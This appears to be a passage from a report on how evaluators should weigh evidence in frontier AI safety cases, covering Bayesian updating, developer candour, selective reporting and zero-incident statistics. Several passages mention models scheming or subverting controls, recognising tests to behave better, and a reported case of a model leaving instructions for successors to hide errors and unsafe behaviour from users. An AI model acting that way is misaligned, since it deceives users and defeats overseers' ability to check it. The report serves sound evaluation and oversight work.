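A quicker method is to add up the doubts. Seven doubts of 0.7% total 4.9%, leaving 95.1% confidence. If confidence in each component were 95%, multiplying the seven together would give only about 70%. A complete safety case also has many more than seven components. With 70 of them at 99.3% each, the total would be about 61%. Barrett and colleagues suspect that developers would struggle to reach 99.3% for even a single component that depends on future events.

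A weakness shared by all seven components can make the 99.3% assigned to each of them too high. If 99.3% is correct for each, the total can't fall below 95.1%, and it rises towards 99.3% if the components tend to fail together. But suppose all seven figures assume that testers drew out the model's full ability, and there is a 10% chance that the testers didn't. If the argument fails in that case, confidence in it falls to about 86% (0.9 × 0.952). Evaluators should therefore list shared assumptions separately and count each of them once.

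Separate arguments for the same claim have the opposite effect, because the claim holds if either argument is sound. If two independent arguments each justify 90% confidence, the chance that both fail is only 1%, so together they justify 99%. Much of this benefit disappears if the arguments share a weakness. If half of each argument's 10% doubt comes from one assumption that both rely on, the combined figure is only about 95%.

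DeepMind's safety case appears to have this kind of double support. It argues that a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested) to cause severe harm, so a model that lacks either should be safe. But a developer that measures both abilities with similar tests could easily make the same mistake in both measurements. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* raises this problem in its defeater table for two claims about what the model cannot do, since both rest on the same method of testing with proxy tasks. A second argument helps most when it would fail for different reasons than the first, as an argument from monitoring would.

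### Apollo's plan to test stated claims

*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes organising embedded evaluation around a developer's written safety claims. Evaluators inside the company would try to verify or falsify these claims and report publicly on the result. The proposal borrows from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries, and Apollo describes it as a minimal starting point.

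The following day, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argued that developers can continue safely only if they can confidently make four claims, which are similar to the four that Apollo will assess at OpenAI. To make the claims testable, Apollo narrowed scheming to the question of whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors.

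Some of the claims are easier to refute than others. One confirmed attempt would refute the claim that a model never attempted subversion during internal use, though no number of clean logs could prove it. The claim that training didn't encourage subversion is harder to refute, because people can disagree about what counts as encouragement. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will see the rewards from training runs alongside any available reasoning, so it could look for cases where a model got a higher reward by evading a control.

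Apollo and OpenAI also need to agree on what counts as subversion before they look at the records. UA.News reports that OpenAI found its GPT-5.6 Sol model had begun, during training, to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Someone could call this subversion because it passes bad habits to a successor, but someone else could reply that the model was deceiving users and left the developer's controls alone. Unless Apollo and OpenAI settle cases like this beforehand, they may argue about the meaning of the word instead of discussing what the model did.

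The main weakness of a claim-based design is that it neglects dangers nobody has made a claim about. The reviewers of DeepMind's case noted that the company's risk categories left out combinations, such as a human criminal working with a misaligned model. A developer might also avoid claims in areas where it expects to do badly. At OpenAI, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, though its reports will at least list the questions it couldn't assess, according to an announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. Developers should therefore pair claim-based work with an open-ended search, such as METR's at OpenAI, in which the evaluator chooses what to look for.

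### Recording predictions before the evidence arrives

Before looking at new evidence, the evaluator should write down their current confidence in the claim, the results they expect if the claim is true and if it is false, and the findings that would change their verdict. Otherwise they can too easily decide afterwards that a result was more or less what they expected.

Suppose an evaluator is 70% confident that a model gives novices no real help with conventional cyberattacks. Novices with only a search engine complete about 4 of 20 practice tasks. The evaluator predicts that novices with the model will also complete about 4 if the claim is true, and 8 or more if it is false. They write down that they will withdraw support if the result is 8 or more, and run a second round with new participants if it is 5 to 7. The result is 7. Because of the written plan, the evaluator has to run the second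 round or explain publicly why not. Without the plan, they might have reasoned that the tasks were a bit easy and that 7 isn't far from 4.

The starting confidence matters because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, people can finish highly confident because they started that way, even when the evidence added almost nothing. The two sets of predictions give the likelihood ratio, so the evaluator can see before running the test whether the result could change their confidence.

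The developer should also say in advance what would change its mind. In DeepMind's case, the reviewers wanted an explanation of what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument. This was especially important because the model's safety depended partly on it lacking situational awareness. That ability makes an AI product more useful, so DeepMind had commercial reasons to develop it.

Evaluators should also form their own view of the dangers before they study the developer's, because people find it much harder to think of a missing danger after reading a polished list. The DeepMind reviewers each read the case alone and noted their concerns before they analysed it together. They recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how harm could occur and then compare their answers with the developer's analysis.

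An evaluator who finds something alarming that wasn't on their list of what would count against the claim should add it, with the date and a note that they thought of it after seeing the evidence. It is also sensible to withhold the exact thresholds from the developer until the results are in, so that nobody can tune the model to pass.

### A dated register of claims

Safety claims often become narrower as a review goes on. A developer may have good reasons for this, since a precise claim is usually better than a vague one. But if the new wording simply replaces the old, readers of the final report may think that the evaluator confirmed the original promise. A register of claims prevents this. The evaluator copies each version word for word, with its date, and notes what changed. An invented register for the cyber claim might look like this:

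| Date | Developer's wording | What the change removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. | (first version) |
| 20 March | The model does not give novices significant help with cyberattacks. | Skilled attackers and attacks by the model itself |
| 9 April | In our tests, the model with its safeguards on did not give novices significant help. | Stolen or unprotected copies, and any use unlike the tests |

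Every row sounds reassuring, and the last may well be true, but it provides almost no evidence about the claim of 2 March. The register should still list that claim as unsupported. The evaluator can then ask why each change happened. There is reason to trust the developer's candour if it says it narrowed the claim because a test went badly, and reason for doubt if it changed the wording without telling anyone, though the cause may only be careless editing.

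Small changes in wording can weaken a claim considerably. In October, Apollo Research wrote that developers must be able to say that strong tests "suggest that the model does not have a propensity for subversion". The November version for the OpenAI pilot, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that strong tests "do not elicit subversion". The first wording is a conclusion about the model, while the second only describes what happened in the tests. "Subversive reasoning would be detected" also became a claim that such reasoning "would be detectable", which could be true even if nobody was looking for it. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to weaken the claims, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) openly describes the work as a pilot with limited access. But a reader who saw only the November wording could easily overestimate what a good result shows.

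A claim can also narrow within a single document. DeepMind's top-level claim covered severe harm in general, but the reviewers concluded that the company probably meant only harm from misalignment. Withdrawing a claim openly is better. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* keeps an entry for an abandoned assumption about oversight in its defeater table, marked "withdrawn", with a note that the original step lacked evidence.

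### Numbers or ratings

The evaluator can record confidence as a number, such as 80%, or as an ordered rating, such as low, moderate or high. People can combine numbers, but if seven components are each rated "high", the evaluator can't tell from the ratings alone whether together they deserve 95% or 70%. Ratings also mean different things to different people. In a post, Redwood Research reports that Anthropic was "moderately confident" in a claim about the reliability of its evidence on its Mythos Preview model, and argues that such assessments are less reliable than developers suggest. One reader might take "moderately" to mean 60% and another 85%, so it is hard to tell how far Redwood and Anthropic disagree.

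But the people who know the numerical methods best have serious doubts about them. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, although trying to do so improved the safety case. They had language models play the part of a panel of experts to make the estimates easier to reproduce. This might make the figures more consistent, but the models could be consistently wrong. Barrett and colleagues also cite two studies of numerical methods. In one, Graydon and Holloway found that the methods can give implausible results and need more validation before anyone relies on them for critical systems. In the other, only 1 of 19 safety practitioners viewed such methods positively, while 13 viewed them negatively. Even Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute figures from their own method mean little and are useful mainly for comparing arguments. *Automating Semantic Analysis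 of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats their view that no single measurement can capture confidence. When two of the DeepMind reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally, the exercise made them think harder, but they had no direct use for the results.

A precise number can also hide how uncertain a claim is. A developer might say that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 while being only 80% confident that its argument for this figure is sound. The safety case with the published defeater table sets a 1 in 10,000 target, and one of its open defeaters is that nobody has derived the figure or assessed the confidence behind it. Engineering standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much rigour a given level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for advanced AI.

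Ratings are probably better for individual defeaters, where a figure like 99.3% would suggest knowledge that nobody has. METR rates the severity of the problems it finds this way. For the overall claim, the evaluator should give a rough range, such as 70% to 85%, so that reviewers at the next stage have an estimate to revise as new evidence comes in. If the report also describes confidence in words, it should define each term as a range, so that "moderately confident" means the same thing in every draft.

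## Revising confidence when new evidence arrives

An evaluator who has written down a starting confidence can calculate how far each new result should move it. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that is easiest to apply with odds. If the evaluator is 80% confident in a claim, the odds are 4 to 1, because they think the claim is four times as likely to be true as false. The rule is

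odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a model would pass a test with probability 0.9 if the safety claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so a pass raises the odds that the claim is true from 4:1 (80%) to 12:1 (about 92%). The likelihood ratio of a fail is 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7, so a fail lowers confidence from 80% to about 36%. A fail changes confidence much more because the evaluator expected a pass. An evaluator who recorded a range can apply the same rule to each end. After a pass, a range of 70% to 85% becomes about 88% to 94%.

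The evaluator's confidence after each of the two possible results, weighted by how likely that result is, averages exactly 80%, the same as before the test. An evaluator who expects to become more confident whatever the test shows has therefore made a mistake.

### A joint belief about the claim and the developer

That calculation assumes the evaluator would have heard about a fail. If the developer ran the test, a pass is weaker evidence when the developer is selective, meaning it may leave out a bad result or rerun the test until it gets a better one. The evaluator therefore needs a probability for each combination of claim (true or false) and developer (candid or selective).

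In an example with invented numbers, the evaluator starts 80% confident that the claim is true and 70% confident that the developer is candid, and treats the two as independent. The probability that both are true is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. At each stage, the evaluator takes the four combinations (claim true or false, developer candid or not), multiplies the probability of each by how likely the new evidence would be in that case, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

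| | Start | After the developer reports a pass | After a reported figure proves wrong | After the evaluator's own test passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, candid developer | 56% | 64% | 24% | 27% |
| True claim, selective developer | 24% | 27% | 62% | 68% |
| False claim, candid developer | 14% | 3% | 1% | under 1% |
| False claim, selective developer | 6% | 6% | 13% | 5% |
| **Claim is true** | 80% | 91% | 86% | 95% |
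| **Developer is selective** | 30% | 33% | 75% | 73% |

The developer first reports that the model passed a safety test. If the claim is true, either kind of developer would report a pass with probability 0.95. If the claim is false, a candid developer, whose test sometimes misses the problem, would report a pass with probability 0.2, and a selective one with probability 0.8. Averaged over the two kinds of developer, the probability of a reported pass when the claim is false is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95 / 0.38 = 2.5, which raises the odds that the claim is true from 4 to 1 to 10 to 1, or 91%. An evaluator certain that the developer was candid would have reached 95%, and one certain that it was selective would have reached only 83%.

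The probability that the developer is selective also rises slightly, from 30% to 33%, although nothing suspicious has happened. It rises because a selective developer, which reports only good news, is more likely to report a pass. Averaged over true and false claims, it would do so 92% of the time, compared with 80% for a candid developer.

Next, the evaluator finds that one figure in the developer's report contradicts the underlying records. Such a mismatch has a probability of 0.05 if the developer is candid and 0.30 if it is selective, so the odds that the developer is selective rise sixfold, to a probability of 75%. The figure does not bear directly on whether the claim is true, but confidence in the claim still falls from 91% to 86%, because the reported pass is much stronger evidence if the developer is candid, and the evaluator now doubts that it is.

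Finally, the evaluator runs their own test, which the model passes. The probability of a pass is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, whatever the developer is like. This result triples the odds that the claim is true, from about 6 to 1 to about 18 to 1, which raises confidence in it to 95%.

Selectivity falls only from 75% to 73%. Before this test, one possible explanation for the reported pass was that the claim was false and the developer had hidden the bad results. The pass in the evaluator's own test makes that explanation less likely, which slightly helps the developer's reputation. But it doesn't explain the wrong figure, so most of the suspicion remains.

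The evaluator now has more confidence in the claim than at any earlier stage, but much less in the developer. A reported pass from this developer had a likelihood ratio of 2.5 at the start and would now have one of only about 1.5, so it would raise confidence in a new claim in the report from 80% to 86% instead of 91%.

### Why two separate scores are not enough

Scoring the claim and candour separately, and treating the two scores as unrelated at each new stage, is simpler but can misjudge the claim. In the example, the wrong figure would have no effect on confidence in the claim, which would stay at 91% and then rise to 97% after the evaluator's test, instead of the correct 95%.

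Unlike the full calculation, the shortcut also gives an answer that depends on the order in which evidence arrives. If the wrong figure had come to light first, confidence in the claim would have stayed at 80% and the probability of selectivity would have risen to 72%. The reported pass would then have raised confidence only to 86%, the same value as before.

In the philosopher Erik Olsson's well-known model, people revise both their belief in a claim and their trust in its source after every report. According to *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019), the model's results depend on the order of the evidence because belief and trust affect each other. In earlier simulations, reported in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018), simulated people who revised their trust this way ended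 up about as accurate in their beliefs as those who never revised it. Those who revised it did slightly worse when the source was fairly reliable, and somewhat better when they started with good background knowledge of how often such claims were true.

Feedback between belief and trust can also entrench disagreement. When von Sydow and colleagues let 50 simulated people share information, some groups settled into opposing beliefs because each came to treat the other side's reports as evidence for its own view. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which real people also trusted sources less after an unexpected claim, such as a recommendation of valium for a severe cough. An evaluator who already thinks a model is dangerous could easily distrust the developer for saying otherwise, then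 dismiss the developer's next piece of evidence because of that distrust.

Evaluators are safest judging a developer's candour by outcomes wherever possible. Von Sydow and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test, whose reliability people can measure because they eventually learn who was pregnant. Similarly, an evaluator can check a sample of the developer's figures against the original records and count how many were right. That count doesn't depend on whether the evaluator finds the safety claim plausible.

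### Trying different starting beliefs

Two reasonable evaluators could see the same evidence but start from different beliefs, so the table below repeats the example with other starting points. In each cell, the first number is confidence in the claim and the second is the probability that the developer is selective.

| Starting beliefs | After the reported pass | After the wrong figure | After the evaluator's test |
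|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 80%, candour 70% | 91%, 33% | 86%, 75% | 95%, 73% |
| Claim 50%, candour 70% | 71%, 39% | 60%, 80% | 82%, 75% |
| Claim 80%, candour 95% | 94%, 6% | 92%, 27% | 97%, 25% |
| Claim 80%, candour 30% | 86%, 73% | 83%, 94% | 94%, 94% |
| Claim 80%, candour 70%, but linked | 86%, 30% | 69%, 72% | 87%, 65% |

The evaluator's initial trust in the developer makes little difference to its final confidence in the claim. Whether it starts out 30% or 95% confident in the developer's candour, it ends up between 94% and 97% confident in the claim, because its own test doesn't depend on the developer. Without that test, the gap would be wider. Starting confidence in the claim matters more, since an evaluator who starts at 50% ends at only 82%.

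In the last row, the developer's candour is no longer independent of whether the claim is true. The developer has a 20% chance of being selective if the claim is true and a 70% chance if it is false, which still gives 30% overall. This seems more realistic, because a company whose model is dangerous has more to hide. The wrong figure now counts directly against the claim, and confidence falls to 69%. After the evaluator's own test, the remaining doubt is 13% instead of 5%. A real evaluator should probably assume some link of this kind, although assuming independence keeps a worked example simple.

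The result also depends on how often candid developers make mistakes. If a candid developer's report contained such an error with probability 0.20 instead of 0.05, the wrong figure would raise the probability that the developer is selective to only 43% and leave the claim's probability at 90%. The evaluator could estimate this error rate from other developers' reports, or from whether this developer's errors always make the model look better.

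A developer can be honest but incompetent, and the example doesn't separate honesty from competence. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model a similar problem, in which a user must decide whether to give tasks to an AI agent of unknown honesty and ability. They note that one observation can move beliefs about honesty and ability in opposite directions. A developer that volunteers a badly run test, for example, looks more honest and less able. They also show that if the user assumes the agent is honest, a failure looks like an honest mistake and the agent can exaggerate safely. More generally, if an evaluator using Bayes' rule starts with 100% confidence in a developer's candour, no number of wrong figures will change it.

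### Evidence that shares a source or a flaw

An evaluator can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* describes sources as independent when each one's report depends on the fact in question and isn't affected by the other reports. Some statisticians prefer to add the logarithms of the ratios, called weights of evidence, but Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) note in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that adding them also requires independence.

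Suppose an evaluator runs two tests of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and the model passes both, meaning that it doesn't complete the attack. Each pass, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the two ratios to get 9 would overstate the evidence, because both tests use the same software, and there is a 20% chance that it has a fault that cuts every model off before it can finish. With that fault, even a dangerous model would pass both tests.

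Each test's ratio stays at 3 if, without the fault, a safe model passes with probability 0.875 and a dangerous one with probability 0.125. A safe model then passes both tests with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875², or about 0.81, and a dangerous one with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125², or about 0.21. The combined likelihood ratio is about 3.8. If the evaluator starts at 80% confidence, one pass justifies 92% and both together justify 94%. Multiplying the two ratios as if the tests were independent would give 97%. Checking the software for the fault would be far more useful than running a third test on the same software.

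In the three-stage example, the evaluator's own test could multiply the odds by 3 only because it didn't share a weakness with the developer's. If the evaluator had borrowed the developer's test questions or scoring software, the ratio would have been closer to 1.

A shared source causes the same problem even when the tests have nothing in common. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) points out that separate observations from one source become dependent when the source's reliability is unknown. Suppose the developer in the example reports ten passes on ten different tests of the same claim. Treating each pass as a separate ratio of 2.5 would multiply the odds by more than 9,500. The correct factor is about 19, because the evaluator began with a 30% chance that the developer was selective. A candid developer would almost never get ten passes with a false claim,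 but a selective one could do so about 11% of the time.

Evaluators should not change their confidence in a claim when someone repeats it without adding new evidence. If a system card reports a test score, and a blog post, a news story and a slide for regulators then repeat it, the evaluator still has one score. Repetition is harder to spot when the later documents round the figure or leave out its source.

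Safeguards can share flaws too. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) warns that when several safety layers run on the same underlying model, their failures are linked. Suppose a filter misses 1 attack in 100, and so does a monitor behind it. If their failures were independent, 1 attack in 10,000 would get past both. But if the monitor misses half of the attacks that the filter missed, 1 in 200 gets past both. The evaluator should therefore test the monitor on attacks that get past the filter.

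### What an uneventful period proves

After release, the developer may report that nothing has gone wrong. Evaluators can then use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the remaining risk. If n independent trials produce no events, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the event's rate is about 3/n, because if the true rate were 3/n, the chance of seeing no events would be (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or roughly 5%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were claiming no deaths or complications from a new kind of operation. They gave it for samples larger than 30.

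If an AI agent completes 1,000 independent tasks without a serious incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 incidents a day at a million daily tasks. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this kind of multiplication to convert a measured failure rate into expected failures, but calls it a first approximation because real failures may be linked or deliberately provoked. The total also depends on what counts as a failure, for example only harmful answers or every answer where the model should have refused.

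For small samples, an exact calculation is better than the rule of three. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on testing evaluation methods, recorded no false alarms on 20 components and calculated an upper limit of 13.9% on the false alarm rate, compared with 15% under the rule of three. Counting the components separately under different operating conditions gave no false alarms in 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%. The paper treats the lower figure as only descriptive, presumably because the same components appear more than once.

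Real use of an AI product often breaks the rule's assumptions. Ten thousand conversations may come from only 50 business customers, each with its own setup of the model. If a fault depends entirely on the setup, the evaluator has 50 trials rather than 10,000, and the upper limit is about 6% instead of 0.03%. Monitoring may also miss events. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

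The trials also need to resemble the use that the claim covers. A month of office work without incidents is weak evidence of how a model will behave when criminals attack it. If the developer changes the model substantially, the evaluator must start counting again. Test results need extra caution because a model may recognise that it is being tested. The evaluator also cannot choose an incident-free period after the fact, since almost any product has one between two incidents.

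*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding several upper limits gives an overly pessimistic total, and that mixing methods can make comparisons incoherent. Suppose one model has no incidents in 100 trials and another has one. An evaluator who uses the rule of three for the first and the observed rate for the second would report 3% and 1%, and so rank the model with the incident as safer.

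An upper limit doesn't by itself show how much more confident the evaluator should be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates likelihood ratios for a set of 520 harmful prompts that produce no harmful answers. This result favours a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. An evaluator who was 80% confident of the lower rate would move to 98% in the first case and 84% in the second.

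Even one harmful answer in 520 would favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a 1% rate should have produced about five. For very rare harms, using a larger set of prompts soon becomes impractical. Kaur, of the security company APIsec, estimates that even 100,000 prompts with no harmful answers can't double the odds in favour of a halved rate once the original rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

A skilled attack can be much more informative than an ordinary prompt. If an attack would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a single failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to learn as much about a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. A company that advertises only how often its attacks succeed against dangerous models leaves out how often they succeed against safe ones,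 which an evaluator also needs to know.

### Errors people make as evidence accumulates

Few evaluators do these calculations in their heads, and unaided judgement goes wrong in predictable ways. One is anchoring, which means staying too close to a starting number. If a developer's draft starts with a risk estimate of 1%, a reviewer who would otherwise have said 10% may settle on 3%, even after finding good reasons to reject the developer's estimate.

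People can also make the opposite mistake and give too much weight to the latest evidence, which psychologists call a recency effect. *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing* describes an experiment in which 57 auditors assessed whether a company's internal controls would prevent serious accounting errors. They all received the same two favourable and two unfavourable pieces of evidence, but some saw the favourable ones first and others saw them last. They revised their confidence in the controls after each piece and gave more weight to the later evidence.

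A model by the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn explains how this can happen. In the model, people adjust their current belief after each new item, and the same bad news lowers a high belief more than a low one. Suppose each favourable item closes 30% of the gap to full confidence and each unfavourable item removes 30% of current confidence. Starting from 50%, two favourable items followed by two unfavourable ones lead to 37%. The same items in reverse order lead to 63%. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) notes that the model predicts no such effect when all the evidence points the same way, so the danger is greatest in reviews with mixed results.

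Pietsch and Messier (2017) report that studies in auditing, financial accounting and tax generally confirm the recency effect, although various factors weaken it. Experience seems to be one of them, according to an experiment with auditors in *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994). This is only modestly reassuring for AI safety, because few people in the field have reviewed more than a handful of risk reports.

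Recent evidence suggests that the effect occurs mainly in a minority of people. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, asked participants to judge which of two possibilities was true from four signals that arrived one at a time. The order swayed only a quarter to a third of them. But when three signals supported one possibility and the last supported the other, this minority rated the first possibility 25 to 57 percentage points less likely than when the conflicting signal had come earlier. Many favoured the wrong answer, even though most of the evidence was against it.

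The majority handled order well but made a different error. To measure it, Sarnoff gave the same people a starting probability and a single signal, without the earlier steps. When people had built up that starting belief themselves, signal by signal, they reacted more strongly to evidence that agreed with it and less to evidence that didn't than when they were simply given it. This made their estimates up to 15 points more extreme. The task was abstract and the signals were simple, so the size of the error may be different in a real review. Still, an evaluator who has followed a developer for months could easily become more certain than someone who read the whole file in a day.

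Both errors matter in a staged review because the developer often controls the timing. A company could send its most reassuring results just before the evaluator writes the verdict, or an incident in the final week could outweigh months of sound testing. The simplest precaution is to keep a list of every piece of evidence with its estimated likelihood ratio. At each stage, the evaluator can recalculate from their starting beliefs and compare the result with their intuitive judgement. If the two are far apart, either the list is missing something or the latest news has had too much influence. The ratios are human estimates too, so it also helps to have a colleague estimate them separately, taking the evidence in a different order.

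## Discounting selected results and tests the model may recognise

A good result is weak evidence for a safety claim if it would probably have appeared even if the claim were false. This can happen when a developer chooses which results to show, or when a model recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. The reported figures may be accurate in both cases, so checking them against the records won't reveal the problem.

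In the earlier example, a safe model passes the test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If the developer selects which results to report, or the model recognises the test, the probability of a pass barely changes for a safe model but rises for an unsafe one. The ratio therefore falls towards 1, and the evaluator has to estimate how far.

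### What a missing result means

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately concluded that a buyer should assume the worst when a seller knows a product's quality but keeps quiet about it.

The same argument applies to a developer that has scored its model's safety from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with every score equally likely. The developer can show the score or say nothing, but it can't lie, and it wants the evaluator to believe the score is high. If every developer kept quiet, the evaluator would guess the average, 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 would then do better to show their scores. Once they do, silence means a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so developers with a 3 show theirs as well. The remaining scores average 1.5, so developers with a 2 show theirs too. Only developers with a 1 gain nothing by showing their score, so the evaluator is right to treat silence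 as a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

Unravelling requires that the developer can prove its score without giving anything up, that the evaluator knows the score exists, and that both sides follow the reasoning. The first condition often fails in AI. For example, OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo to protect its security or intellectual property, so even a good result might stay hidden. An evaluator can remove some of these excuses by offering to read a sensitive result on the developer's premises. If the developer still refuses, its silence is stronger evidence of a bad result.

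The second condition often fails too. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that unravelling stops when the receiver can't tell whether the evidence exists. He considered company managers who may or may not have learned something about their firm's value. Some managers stay silent because they have nothing to report, so investors can't tell which silent managers are withholding bad news.

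Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer never scored its model. Developers with a 1 or a 2 now stay silent, because the evaluator's best guess about a silent developer is about 2.6. The guess is that high because most silent developers have no score and their models are average. If the chance that no score exists is only 10%, the best guess falls to about 1.7, and only developers with a 1 gain from silence.

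An evaluator can calculate in a similar way how much a missing result should lower confidence in a safety claim. Suppose the developer reports every pass and hides every fail on the test with a likelihood ratio of 3. An evaluator starts 80% confident in the claim and hears nothing about the test. If there was a 50% chance that the developer ran it, confidence should fall to 72%. If the chance was 90%, confidence should fall to 51%. If the developer certainly ran it, silence should lower confidence as much as a reported fail would, to 36%.

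Finding out which tests a developer ran can therefore be as useful as seeing another result. The evaluator can ask for a list of every run, including abandoned ones, and a written statement that the list is complete. A false statement would be much harder to explain as an oversight than an omission from a report.

People don't draw these conclusions reliably. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested disclosure theory with a simple laboratory game in which senders chose whether to reveal private information and receivers then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and held back unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough when senders stayed silent. How much senders held back depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average.

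If every developer has a score on the 1-to-5 scale and those with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, the silent developers' scores average 1.5. An evaluator who guesses 2.5 is too generous and rewards developers for hiding a 2.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism in receivers who had no repeated feedback. AI evaluators are usually in the same position, since they rarely learn what a missing result would have shown. Professional reviewers may be warier than participants in a laboratory game, but evaluators shouldn't count on that. Writing down an estimate for each missing result would at least let them compare their estimate with the real figure if it ever came out.

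### Reporting the best of many attempts

A developer can also mislead by trying repeatedly and reporting only the best result. Suppose it trains 27 equally good versions of a model, whose scores vary by luck, independently and normally around the same mean. On average, the highest score will be about two standard deviations above the mean. The best of 27 versions will score at least that high about 46% of the time, compared with about 2% for a single version.

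The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta also tested 16 versions on the site's ranking for models that handle images. A few companies could test many versions at once and publish only the score they preferred.

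Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private versions' final scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained. Instead, they submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points. If that is the usual 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and chance could easily produce a 17-point gap between identical copies. On the same assumption, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, which is enough to overtake several competitors.

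Researchers submitted two different versions of a model to Chatbot Arena, where they scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, in which case it is sensible for a developer to release the better version. But the published score doesn't separate quality from luck. An evaluator can do so by testing the chosen version again on new questions, because any advantage that came from luck should mostly disappear. It is also important to test the version that the developer will release, since Chatbot Arena didn't guarantee that the ranked version matched the one available to the public.

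*The Leaderboard Illusion* is less reliable on the size of the effect. It gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Several of its authors also acknowledge that they work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking. Neither problem undermines the experiment with identical copies, which shows that chance alone can give the same model different scores.

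The calculation for 27 versions assumes that chance affects each version's score independently. In practice, versions of a model share most of their training and tend to get the same questions wrong, so the developer has fewer independent chances of a lucky score. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly the scores are correlated.

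The right correlation can be hard to identify. In one family of models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 across all the individual questions but only 0.46 for the overall score. The overall score gave equal weight to two benchmarks, one with 14,042 questions and the other with 1,319. Scores on a small benchmark vary more by chance, so the smaller one caused about 91% of the variation in the overall score. If all 27 scores have the same correlation ρ, luck raises the best of them by about

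2 × √(1 − ρ) standard deviations.

The effect of selection is 1.5 standard deviations when the correlation is 0.46, but only 0.6 when it is 0.90. An evaluator who used the correlation across individual questions, 0.90, would underestimate the effect by more than half. But the correlation for the overall score rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated the choice of subjects in the larger benchmark, rather than the choice of questions, as the source of random variation. The evaluator therefore has to decide which parts of the test could reasonably have been different.

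Safety tests often have a simple pass mark. The table below shows results for a hypothetical developer who takes the same test as before up to a set number of times, stops at the first pass, and reports only that pass. The calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the evaluator starts 80% confident in the claim.

| Attempts allowed | Likelihood ratio of the reported pass | Confidence in the claim |
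|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 89% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 86% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.03 | 80% |

Learning that a model passed at least once in ten attempts is almost no evidence of safety, because even an unsafe model would do so 97% of the time. The full record would be far more useful. Suppose the model failed twice and then passed. An evaluator who hears only about the pass, and thinks it was the first attempt, becomes 92% confident that the model is safe. An evaluator who sees all three results should be only 20% confident, because an unsafe model is about 16 times as likely as a safe one to produce them.

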